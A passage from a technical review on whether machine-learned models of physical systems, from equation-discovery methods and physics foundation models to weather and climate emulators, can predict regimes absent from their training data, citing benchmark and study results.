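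| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.496 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.496 | 0.048 |

A small extra term did little harm, but a large one ruined the forecast. It also distorted the diffusion estimate, because the search adjusted diffusion to compensate for the missing effect. The speed estimate remained correct, so one plausible coefficient is no evidence that the others are right. Users should be able to spot the problem from a poor fit to the 16 snapshots, since fitting error and forecast error were strongly correlated in a related test.

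Some effects don't add. If a predator needs a time h to handle each prey, predators eat at the rate βuv/(1 + βhu) instead of βuv. Handling time has no effect unless predators are feeding, so no training environment could isolate it, and the user would need environments that already contain both.

### A learned vocabulary of equations

The second method, FoundPDE (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), learns from examples which equations are plausible. It is a Transformer trained on 512,000 simulated trajectories from 20 families of equations in one space dimension, such as the heat, wave and Burgers equations. The model reads a trajectory and writes an equation for it, one symbol at a time. An optional second step adjusts the coefficients to fit the data but cannot add or remove terms.

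Across 19 families, the model identified the right one for 97.34% of trajectories with coefficients in the training range and 90.53% of 5,120 trajectories with at least one coefficient outside it. The extrapolation was mild, because most training coefficients went up to 1.9 times a reference value and the test coefficients ranged from 1.91 to at most 2.5 times that value.

The failures were concentrated in a few families:

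| Family | Right family outside the range | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 100% | None |
| Advection | 99.6% | None |
| Wave | 76.1% | Klein–Gordon equation |
| Heat | 67.3% | Conservation law with cubic flux |
| Viscous conservation law with sine flux | 65.1% | Same law with linear flux |

For the heat equation, the model tended to do worse further from the training range, which covered diffusion coefficients up to 0.0057. Below 0.0065, it recognised at least seven of the eight trajectories for every equation, but between 0.0068 and 0.0075 it sometimes recognised only two.

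Identifying the correct family of equations does not guarantee a useful equation. For advection at speeds between −2.5 and −1.91, the model almost always chose the right family but gave every speed the wrong sign, even though training had included negative speeds down to −1.9. The predicted wave therefore travelled in the wrong direction. Conversely, a wrong equation can fit the observed data well. When the model mistook one reaction equation for another, the median error over the observed period was only 0.033, but such an equation may still fail later or at other parameter values.

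More training did not always improve extrapolation. A version trained on a quarter of the data, for half as many passes, recognised 98.5% of the heat trajectories outside the training range, compared with 67.3% for the main version. For one reaction family, more training raised the figure from 65.8% to 89.3%. Both versions had the same physics built in, so these differences come from training, and a user can't predict them from the list of families.

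A learned vocabulary has an advantage when data are noisy. Liu and colleagues compared FoundPDE with SINDy on 80 trajectories from four reaction equations and gave SINDy a list that included all the right terms. With clean data, FoundPDE found the right terms for 68 trajectories and SINDy for 50. With 1% noise, the counts fell to 54 for FoundPDE and at most 9 for SINDy, or 17 for a version of SINDy designed for noisy data. SINDy has to estimate derivatives from the measurements, which is difficult on a coarse grid. With clean data and the right terms, SINDy's coefficients were more accurate than FoundPDE's.

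Liu and colleagues also tried a procedure for equations outside the vocabulary. Like operator splitting, it relies on effects that add. It identifies the strongest effect, subtracts its contribution from the data, and runs the model again on the remainder. A version of the model trained on only four simple families recovered all three two-term equations in the test. But for advection with diffusion, the model initially identified a Burgers equation from 12 of 20 trajectories and advection from 8. The procedure selected advection because the coefficients estimated for advection varied less between trajectories.

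FoundPDE identifies an equation for a target that someone has already observed. To predict the dynamics at an unobserved parameter value, the user also has to know which coefficients depend on the parameter, and how. A single equation with fixed coefficients does not contain this information, but SINDyCP learns it from several environments.

### Symmetries and units

A symmetry is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution, such as the sign reversal that links the two Duffing valleys. Most symmetries link states at the same parameter values, so they don't help with unseen parameter values. A change of units can help because it also changes the parameters.

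Consider three flows in containers of the same shape:

| Speed | Length | Viscosity | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

If we measure lengths in units of the container's length L, speeds in units of the typical speed U, and times in units of L/U, the equation for an incompressible fluid becomes

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

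The Reynolds number Re is the only parameter left, so the first two flows are the same flow in different units. A surrogate trained on the first can therefore predict the second without extrapolating, even though the second is ten times faster. The user divides the velocities by 10, multiplies the lengths by 10, runs the surrogate and converts the results back. One time unit in the surrogate corresponds to 0.01 in the smaller container. The third flow's speed and length each occur in one of the other two flows, but its Reynolds number is 100 instead of 1,000. Changing units does not change the Reynolds number, so the third flow remains outside the training range.

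Units can also replace knowledge of the equation. In x' = px − x³, suppose the user doesn't know the right-hand side. They know only that it depends on x, on a positive rate p, and on one fixed constant k with units of 1/(x² · time). The units then require that

x' = p√(p/k) · Φ(x√(k/p))

for some unknown function Φ. Perfect data at p = 1, with k = 1, show that Φ(y) = y − y³. At p = 4, the formula gives 8(x/2 − x³/8) = 4x − x³, which is correct. One training value is enough here, while the assumption of linearity needed two. The rival equation with the factors (p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3) is excluded because 1, 2 and 3 would be additional constants with units of their own. But the formula cannot cross the bifurcation at p = 0. Negative values of p need a second unknown function, about which data at positive p provide no information.

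This reasoning fails if the user overlooks a relevant quantity. If the fluid has a free surface, gravity also matters, and its effect depends on the Froude number U/√(gL). If U and L are in metres and seconds, so that g = 9.8, the Froude number is 0.32 for the first flow and 10.1 for the second. Their waves would be very different, although their Reynolds numbers are equal.

Li, Lanthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations*, use changes of scale to link different Reynolds numbers. A section half the width of a flow at Reynolds number 1,000, when enlarged to full size, obeys the equation for Reynolds number 500, with boundary values taken from the surrounding flow. A section a quarter of the width gives 250. They add a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between the model's predictions for the whole flow and for the enlarged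 section. With this term, a model trained at Reynolds number 1,000 generalised to Reynolds numbers from 250 to 10,000.

The link is weaker for higher Reynolds numbers. A region one tenth as wide as a flow at Reynolds number 10,000 obeys the equation for 1,000, but this does not determine how such regions affect one another. The method reduced the error by 34% on average, but that average includes other kinds of equation, so it does not show how accuracy changes between 1,000 and 10,000. Some climate emulators use a related idea, rescaling their inputs so that the range of the inputs changes little as the climate warms.

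### Conserved quantities

A conservation law restricts where a trajectory can go. For instance, if a model of a frictionless pendulum conserves energy exactly, numerical errors can't make its swings slowly grow or die out. A conservation law can sometimes single out one vector field, but usually only together with other assumptions.

For unseen parameter values there is a further difficulty, because the conserved quantity may itself depend on the parameter. The pendulum's energy is

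E = ω²/2 − α² cos θ

Suppose a model learns this energy at α = 1 and is then used for a target with α = 2. For a pendulum released at rest at 90°, it predicts a speed of 1.41 at the bottom, but the true speed is 2.83. The model conserves the energy it learned, but that energy is wrong for the target. To correct it, the user needs to know how α enters the formula, which means knowing part of the equation.

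Imposing a conservation law that does not hold can also make a model predict the wrong kind of long-term behaviour. A pendulum with slight friction eventually comes to rest, but a model that conserves energy predicts that it will swing forever. The predicted and actual motion may be hard to tell apart over a few swings, so a short test might not reveal the mistake.

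## Large pretrained physics models and the use of context

A symmetry or conservation law helps only a user who knows that the target obeys it. Another strategy is to train one large model on so many systems that the target will resemble one of them. Researchers call such a model a physics foundation model, by analogy with large language models. If the strategy worked completely, the model could handle an unseen viscosity by interpolation, and the user would not need to know the equation.

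### Training and use

*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "train once, deploy anywhere". Its model, GPhyT, is a Transformer trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including shock waves, convection and flows past obstacles. It receives four successive frames of a simulation, estimates the rate of change and predicts the next frame. The input doesn't include the equation or the coefficients, so the model has to infer what it needs from the frames.

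Heat spreading along a bar is a simple example of why several frames can be enough. If the temperature profile is a sine wave, diffusion multiplies the wave's height by the same factor in every time step. This factor can't be found from a single frame with height 1, but if the second frame has height 0.9, the third will have height 0.81. A model can forecast at a diffusion coefficient it has never seen if it has learned this rule, but not if it has memorised the decay rates in its training data.

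On familiar kinds of system, GPhyT's median one-step error was about a seventh of the next-best model's. For new systems, Wiesner and colleagues claim only that its forecasts are physically plausible. This is a weak standard, because a forecast can look like a real flow and still put the vortices in the wrong places. Wiesner and colleagues also say that none of the models they tested could replace a numerical solver.

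Most physics foundation models still need fine-tuning on data from the target, which can make them worse at problems they learned in pretraining. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) studied Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 physical scenarios, none of which included flow past a cylinder. After 20 passes through simulated cylinder data, its one-step error on one of the original wave problems was 35 times as high, though still only about 0.04. The largest absolute increase was for sound waves in a maze, where the error rose from 0.04 to 0.40, while the error on a magnetohydrodynamics example barely changed.

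When Mian and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, on laboratory measurements of the same flow, it lost much of its accuracy on the simulated cylinder. Mixing in 1% of simulated data prevented most of this loss. They tested this only for the cylinder simulations, not for the original 19 scenarios.

### PhysBiasBench

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called PhysBiasBench to find out where such models fail. They tested five architectures, including GPhyT, on eight equations. For each architecture, they trained one model from scratch and fine-tuned three pretrained models of different sizes. The models received five frames and predicted the next ten.

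The tests form a five-by-five grid for each equation. One axis is the complexity of the initial field, such as the number of blobs. The other, called "dynamic scale", is the time between frames rather than a physical coefficient. Chu and colleagues simulated each trajectory once and then kept every frame, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. Training covered three of the 25 combinations, with the middle three time steps and the middle three levels of complexity.

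In the hardest cells, the error was about seven to eight times the average for the three training cells. The typical increase was smaller. New time steps raised the error more than new initial fields did, with a median ratio of 1.9 for unseen time steps and 1.3 for unseen complexity.

These results provide little evidence about generalisation to unseen physical regimes. If u' = F(u), tripling the time between frames has the same effect as tripling F. The system follows the same trajectories three times as fast, so its attractors, basins and bifurcations stay the same. Kolmogorov flow is an exception, because its "complexity" axis changes the forcing pattern and therefore the equation.

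Five frames are usually enough to tell how fast the field is changing, so missing data can't be the main explanation for the failures. For the wave equation, the error was about nine times the reference even at the shortest time step, where the field changes least between frames. The models had probably learned how much a field typically changes per frame in training. If so, a user with closely spaced frames could avoid the problem by supplying only every second one.

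Chu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without pretraining, and found that pretraining increased the error in 37.5% of the 40 combinations of architecture and equation. The average increase was 2.3%, but only because pretraining tripled the error of the Poseidon model on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population and is the easiest of the eight equations for most models. Without that case, pretraining would have reduced the error by about 2.7% on average. Larger pretrained models were often better, but the largest size was the best in only 23 of the 40 combinations.

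The benchmark also held the amount of training data fixed, so it does not test whether pretraining helps most when data from the target are scarce, as one would expect.

The ratios must also be interpreted carefully because they can rise when forecasts improve. When the training data included more complex cases, the average error at unseen time steps fell from 0.436 to 0.424, but the ratio rose from 4.3 to 5.0 because the error in the training cells fell more.

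### A numerical solver as teacher

Wei, Li and Thuerey (2026), in *Solver-as-Teacher*, changed the physical coefficients themselves. Their method addresses a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the next frame from correct frames but must later work from its own imperfect predictions. It has three steps:

1. The model makes a forecast of several steps, usually five.
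2. From each state in the forecast, a numerical solver computes the correct continuation.
3. Training reduces the difference between the forecast and the solver's continuations.

Wei and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with multi-step training, which also uses the model's own forecasts but checks them against fixed reference trajectories. They trained the models on one set of coefficients and tested them on another without retraining. The table gives the root mean squared error over 50 steps, averaged over three or four architectures. Errors are in the units of each field, so they are comparable only within a row.

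| System | Change at the target | Ordinary fine-tuning | Multi-step training | Solver as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 2D | Diffusion and convection divided by 3 | 0.086 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 2D | Nonlinear term a third stronger | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| Kolmogorov flow, 2D | Viscosity and drag halved | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| Burgers, 3D | Convection divided by 3 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
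| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 3D | Nonlinear term a third stronger | 2.68 | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| Kolmogorov flow, 3D | Viscosity halved | 1.07 | 0.199 | 0.193 |
| Decaying turbulence, 3D | Viscosity doubled | 0.249 | 0.043 | 0.037 |

The solver-taught models had the lowest error on every target, but multi-step training alone achieved most of the large gains in three dimensions. Adding the solver's corrections reduced the error by a further 1 to 15%. One unstable architecture also raises the average error for ordinary fine-tuning. On the three-dimensional Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation at the training coefficients, the solver reduced that architecture's error from 6.25 to 0.28, but another's only from 0.176 to 0.168.

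Three of the seven changes are milder than they look. In the two-dimensional Burgers test, both terms of the equation are a third as large, so the field follows the same trajectories at a third of the speed. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic flame fronts, the nonlinear term is quadratic, so making it a third stronger gives the same solutions with the field three quarters as large. The other four tests change the Reynolds number.

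The models could not reliably detect any of these changes because they received only one frame of the target and no coefficients. A model given the same frame at two viscosities has to make the same forecast for both, so it can generally do no better than reproduce the training equation. On the two-dimensional Burgers target, the four solver-taught architectures had almost the same error (standard deviation 0.001). This suggests that most of the remaining error comes from the difference between the training and target equations, not from flaws in the models.

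The solver uses the complete training equation, including its coefficients, so it can give the correct rate of change at any state, even one that no training trajectory visited. It doesn't provide information about other parameter values, because in training it always uses the old coefficients. The improvement at shifted coefficients therefore comes from modelling the old dynamics more accurately and stably, which helps when the new dynamics are similar. On two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow, with viscosity and drag both halved, the error stayed high with every method.

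A user who knows the target's coefficients could run the solver with them and train on the results, but the target would then no longer be unseen. The user might not even need a surrogate. In Wei and colleagues' timings, the solver was faster than the fastest surrogate in six of ten cases, although the surrogate was about three times as fast in the most computationally demanding ones. The method also depends on a good solver. When Wei and colleagues made the grid so coarse that the solver diverged, the error of the models trained with it tripled. They did not test equations known to be incomplete.

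### Inferring the system from a trajectory

More context can reveal information about a system that a single frame doesn't provide. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) distinguishes between recognising an environment from training and learning a new one from context. A model that only recognises environments estimates the probability of each training environment and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

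Suppose such a model has learned x' = px − x³ at p = 1, 2 and 3, and receives context from p = 4. Any average of its three learned fields has a p of at most 3, so its stable points are no further out than ±1.73, while the true ones are at ±2. A model that has learned the form of the equation in training can instead work out the value of p from the context. If the context shows that x' = 3 at x = 1, then p = x'/x + x² = 4, and the model can predict the whole field.

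*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a model that combines several small recurrent networks called experts. At each step, DynaMix compares the current state with the supplied trajectory, uses the most similar parts to set a weight for each expert, and takes the weighted average of the experts' predictions of the next state. The weights change with the state, so the model can produce dynamics that no single expert represents.

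Hemmer and Durstewitz trained DynaMix on 34 chaotic and cyclic systems and tested it on 54 others. In the main test, DynaMix received 2,000 time steps from each target as context, though about 500 were often enough. It reproduced long-run statistics better than general time-series models, some of which repeat patterns from the context. On Lorenz-63, for example, the time-series model Chronos produced an almost periodic forecast with a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02, compared with 0.96 for DynaMix's forecast and a true value of 0.87.

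DynaMix did about as well as surrogates trained from scratch on the same context. Pretraining therefore saved the user from training a new model, but the user still had to observe the target. DynaMix also forecast correctly from some starting states outside the context, including in the Selkov system. However, it has no input for a control parameter, so a user with a recording at ρ = 28 can't use it to predict what happens at ρ = 20. Hemmer and Durstewitz list tipping points among DynaMix's main difficulties.

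Experiments with visual world models, which predict the next image after an action, give clearer evidence that such models use the dynamics in the context. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and supplied records of random actions in the target environment, each with an image before and after the action. In one environment, a force moves a point mass, and the model was tested on two force strengths that were absent from training. It identified the correct next image among 64 with 11.7% accuracy without context and 32.9% with 256 records, while guessing would give 1.6%. The context helped a lot, but the model was still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

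In a grid world, Yan and colleagues trained models on single rules of motion and tested them on unseen pairs of rules. They then altered the context:

| Context | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 256 records with the right rules | 69.1% |
| The same rules on a different map | 69.1% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% |
| The wrong rules on the same map | 22.0% |

Context from a different map did no harm, but context with the wrong rules was worse than none, so the model was using the effects of actions as well as the appearance of the scene. It could still miss what was new about a target. Under one unseen rule, a gate sometimes blocked horizontal movement. Context improved overall accuracy under this rule but lowered it in the cases where the gate should have blocked the movement.

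### What "zero-shot" leaves out

The tests below are all zero-shot, but the models received very different amounts of data from the target:

| Test | Data from the target |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, shifted coefficients | One frame |
| Wiesner and colleagues, new systems | Four frames |
| Hemmer and Durstewitz, main test | 2,000 time steps |
| Yan and colleagues, new forces | Up to 256 observed actions |

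A single frame gives only a starting state, but the longer records are evidence about the target's dynamics. These models therefore have the same limit as adaptation, since they can't help when nobody can record the regime of interest. The feature extrapolation of Trede and colleagues is zero-shot in a stricter sense because it needs no observations of the target.

### The case for scale

Broader training makes some targets easier to forecast. To train the model *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) generated about 20,000 chaotic systems by changing the parameters of 129 known ones and coupling them in pairs. They set aside 20 of the known systems, and everything derived from them, for testing. With the total amount of data held constant, the forecasting error on unseen systems fell as the number of different training systems grew. Panda could also forecast some partial differential equations,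 although it had trained only on ordinary ones.

Lai and colleagues kept only chaotic systems, so the test systems were new but showed the same kind of behaviour as the training systems. They measured mainly short-term accuracy, on which Panda did better than DynaMix. Hemmer and Durstewitz found that DynaMix did better on long-run statistics.

Simulations can also cover regimes that nobody could safely record, such as the collapse of a power grid. Training a model on both sides of many simulated tipping points gives it examples of what can happen beyond them. The knowledge about the target then comes from the people who wrote the simulators, and the model can be wrong if their equations omit something important.

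No training set can cover every combination of coefficients, geometry and forcing. Ten values for each of six coefficients already give a million combinations. Operator splitting reduces the number needed, but only when the effects are additive.

Including the right system in the training set may not be enough to determine the forecast. The equation x' = px − x³ and its rival with the factors (p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3) are identical at p = 3, so a model trained on both cannot distinguish them if its context comes only from p = 3. Its forecast for p = 4 will depend on how common each kind of system was in the training data, which may not match how common it is in the world.

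## Weather and climate emulators outside their training record

Prediction outside the training data has had its most extensive practical tests in weather and climate. Pretraining on many systems is of limited help here, because the observations come from one planet that has warmed along one path. Researchers train most learned models of the atmosphere, called emulators, on ERA5, a record of global weather that combines observations with a numerical model.

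A weather forecast starts from the observed state and covers several days, whereas a climate simulation covers decades. Over that time the starting state stops mattering, and the statistics depend on slowly changing conditions, mainly sea surface temperature and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂). In a model of the atmosphere alone, these two act as control parameters. The sea surface has warmed by less than 1 °C on average since 1979, but a common test raises its temperature by 4 °C everywhere. Some places in the warmer climate may still resemble places in the record, as a warmer Paris could resemble today's Madrid, but the record contains no warmer counterpart for the warmest tropical seas.

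Good results on held-out years are weak evidence that an emulator will be accurate in a much warmer climate. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, tested the emulator ACE2 on the years 2001 to 2010, which were left out of its training. But the training data covered 1940 to 1995 and most years from 2011 onwards, so the test years fell between years used for training. Most emulators are trained on forecasts of a few days, and according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a lower error on these forecasts does not guarantee a more accurate response to changed conditions.

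### Storms stronger than any in training

An unusually strong storm is an unseen state, not an unseen parameter value. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) withheld such storms from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet. Strong tropical storms have low pressure at their centre, so the team removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made another training set by removing a random quarter of the data while keeping all the strong storms.

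Five copies of the model were trained on each data set and tested on 20 storms with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the models trained on the full or randomly reduced data fell below 970 hPa, while forecasts from the models trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. When a forecast started after a storm's pressure had already fallen below the 988 hPa threshold, the models trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in their training data.

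The usual scores did not reveal this failure in the intensity forecasts, because all three groups of models were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

The reduced training set still contained equally low pressures in cyclones outside the tropics, but these did not help the model predict tropical storms. Cyclones outside the tropics get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical storms get it from condensing water vapour.

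Training on strong tropical storms from one ocean helped FourCastNet predict them in another. Sun and colleagues trained more versions of the model with strong storms removed from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, then tested each version on Category 5 storms in the ocean where they had been removed. These models predicted that the storms would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. They could have failed, since the inputs implicitly reveal the location, but FourCastNet apparently learned relationships that hold in both oceans. It could not extend those relationships to storms stronger than any in its training data.

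Physical constraints might not solve the problem. In a real tropical storm, wind and pressure differences approximately balance above the lowest layer of air. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the training data included strong storms, so the violation can't explain why only the models trained without them failed. Sun and colleagues tested one architecture and one kind of extreme, so other models and events may behave differently.

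### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used naturally occurring records. They compared each place's weather in 2020 with all values for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They then compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution numerical forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF.

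The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the maximum in their training data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, so a model trained on squared error would miss the record even if it had learned the probabilities perfectly. HRES is a single simulation, so it would give a high close to 36 or 42 °C.

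Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two learned models that each produce many possible forecasts, against ECMWF's set of 50 numerical forecasts for heat records set over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every ECMWF forecast, compared with 11 to 21% for GenCast and 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction cut ECMWF's share to 9 to 16%, so most of its misses came from correctable errors. The learned models still gave better probabilities than the corrected forecasts.

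The ranking depended partly on which data Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. The learned models did better against ECMWF's own analyses and against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but results against ERA5 were mixed. At the stations, 50 to 52% of the records were still hotter than all the learned models' forecasts, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF.

This is good evidence that learned models can be useful for forecasting record heat, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the April record may be normal for the same place in July, or for somewhere further south in April. The forecast also starts from an observed state, which may already contain much of the heat. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results, from one variable in one year, do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

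Zhang and colleagues point out that similar events elsewhere may also explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because strong storms had not been removed from the models' training data. Training on squared error can't explain FourCastNet's failure, because the versions that succeeded had the same training objective.

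### Two causes that rose together

In climate simulations, the main difficulty is that sea temperature and CO₂ have risen together, so the record mostly shows their combined effect. Let S be the warming of the sea in °C, and measure the rise in CO₂ by C, with C = 1 for the rise that accompanied 1 °C of sea warming. If the land warmed by 1.5 °C over the same period, all of these formulas fit:

land warming = 1.5S
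land warming = 1.5C
land warming = 2C − 0.5S

If the sea warms by 4 °C while CO₂ stays the same, one formula predicts that the land will warm by 6 °C, another predicts no change, and the third predicts that the land will cool by 2 °C.

The emulator ACE2 makes errors of this kind. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, studied a version trained on simulations by SHiELD, a physical model, so they could check its predictions by running SHiELD. When they held CO₂ at its 1979 level but let the sea warm as observed, the emulator's near-surface air temperature rose by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, far less than in SHiELD. The emulator also predicted that the land would cool when the sea was 4 °C warmer.

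The version trained on ERA5 also relies too heavily on CO₂. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) found that it reproduces observed trends in temperature and winds through its CO₂ input, whereas in physical models these trends come mainly from the sea surface.

A third version, ACE2-SOM, includes a simple ocean and was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent CO₂ concentration. It accurately reproduced the climate at three times that concentration but failed when CO₂ quadrupled abruptly. The ocean should have stayed cool for years and slowed the warming of the air, but the lower atmosphere in ACE2-SOM reached its final state in about 90 days. The high-CO₂ training data all came from climates with warm seas, so they contained no examples of how the air behaves before the sea has warmed.

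### Eight emulators under a warmer sea

Leaving CO₂ out of the inputs does not solve the problem. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators that received sea temperature and sea ice but no CO₂. It excluded CO₂ because a model can infer the date from the gas's steady rise and memorise when particular events happened. The emulators were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, except DLESyM, which also used data up to mid-2016. The table compares their warming in the following decade with their response to a sea surface 4 °C warmer.

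| Emulators | Warming from 2015 to 2024 | Response to a sea 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Fairly accurate | Close to a physical model, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Fairly accurate | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

(NeuralGCM counts twice among the eight, because its developers submitted two versions that differ in resolution.)

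Results for the held-out decade revealed some of the problems, since the three emulators that underestimated recent warming were also the ones that cooled the land. But ArchesWeather matched the recent warming and still missed the stronger warming over land. Results for the training period were less informative, because cBottle-1.3 had reproduced that period's warming trend fairly well.

These emulators had no CO₂ input, so confusion between two inputs can't explain why they cooled the land. Henn and colleagues consider another possible cause, which is how the models fill in sea temperature over land, where it has no value. Several use a constant, which stayed the same when the sea became 4 °C warmer. This could have kept the land cool in cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5. However, ArchesWeather also used constants and its land warmed, while ACE2.1 used none and its land cooled, so other factors such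 as the architecture must matter too. DLESyM extends sea temperatures across the continents, and the test raised these values as well, so its realistic warming over land may come partly from the warmer input there.

Emulators that don't take CO₂ as an input can also learn to predict its effects from sea temperature. Greenhouse gases and ozone loss have cooled the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Baxter and colleagues found that most of the emulators reproduce this cooling even though neither cause is an input. They probably predict it from warmer seas, which works in the historical record but would be wrong if only the sea warmed. One emulator matched the observed timing of a roughly two-year cycle in the stratospheric winds only during its training period, which suggests that it had memorised that timing.

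### Training on simulations of warmer climates

The most direct remedy is to simulate the missing conditions with a physical model and add the output to the training data. *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling* (2020) states that simulating a warming climate with learned models of processes too small for the climate model's grid requires training them on both the present climate and a warm one. A fairly short high-resolution simulation of the warm climate is enough.

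Clark and colleagues designed simulations to separate sea temperature from CO₂. They ran SHiELD nine times, for five years each. In each run, the sea warmed by 1 °C per year, while CO₂ jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. That central value was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration. They then trained a new version of ACE on 90 years of simulations, drawn equally from historical conditions, settled climates and the new runs.

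The new emulator's error in the pattern of near-surface warming was only 0.22 °C when the sea was 4 °C warmer. It also reproduced the gradual response to an abrupt quadrupling of CO₂. A comparison model with the same architecture and amount of data, but trained without the new runs, had still not reached the right climate after ten years.

Forcing the emulator to conserve energy helped less. It slowed the response of models trained without the new runs, but not enough. Models trained with the new runs approximately conserved energy without being forced to. As with the pendulum, the conservation law ruled out some wrong answers but was not enough to determine the right one.

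The test at 4 °C is no longer a large extrapolation for this emulator, because its training runs covered sea warming of up to 5 °C at many CO₂ levels. Its information about warmer climates comes from SHiELD and includes any errors in SHiELD's response. Nobody can vary the real climate in this way, and methane or aerosols would need separate simulations. Long runs can still go wrong. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the emulated climate changed abruptly in year 506, and near-surface air warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years. Clark and colleagues have not found the cause.

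### Keeping a physical core

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, numerically solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a network for the remaining processes, such as those in clouds. The equations of motion still hold in a warmer climate, so only the network has to extrapolate. This probably helps NeuralGCM respond realistically to a warmer sea, although DLESyM also did well without solving these equations.

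The learned part of a hybrid model can still cause errors. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that near-surface air in NeuralGCM warmed by 0.86 °C for each degree of sea warming, compared with 1.05 °C in physical models. NeuralGCM also produced strong cooling around the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, which is probably unphysical. The network may have carried over the historical link between warm seas and a cooling stratosphere.

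A physical component helps only with the processes it represents. NeuralGCM has no CO₂ input, so it cannot simulate a change in CO₂ at a fixed sea temperature. Clark and colleagues describe another hybrid, by Mahesh and colleagues, that calculates the heating from CO₂ with a physical model of radiation and adds it to ACE's prediction at every step. When it also had a more local architecture, this hybrid gave the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation after an abrupt change in CO₂. However, its sea temperatures were fixed, and the added heating does not include the rapid response of clouds.

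### Inputs that change little with warming

A third approach is to describe the atmosphere in quantities whose usual range stays about the same as the climate warms. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) did this for networks that predict the effects of rising moist air. One change was to replace specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air, with relative humidity, the vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold before it condenses. This maximum grows roughly exponentially with temperature. Near sea level, it is about:

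| | 27 °C | 31 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum water vapour (grams per kilogram) | 22.5 | 28.4 |
| Water vapour at 80% relative humidity | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Suppose rain starts at 80% relative humidity, and a network learns this from air at 27 °C. If its input is specific humidity, it learns a threshold of 18.0 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air. At 31 °C that is only 63% relative humidity, so the network predicts rain in air that is much too dry for it. Air at 31 °C and 80% relative humidity contains 22.8 grams per kilogram, a value that never occurred in training because air at 27 °C cannot hold that much. If the input is relative humidity, the threshold is 80% in both climates, and the network does not have to extrapolate.

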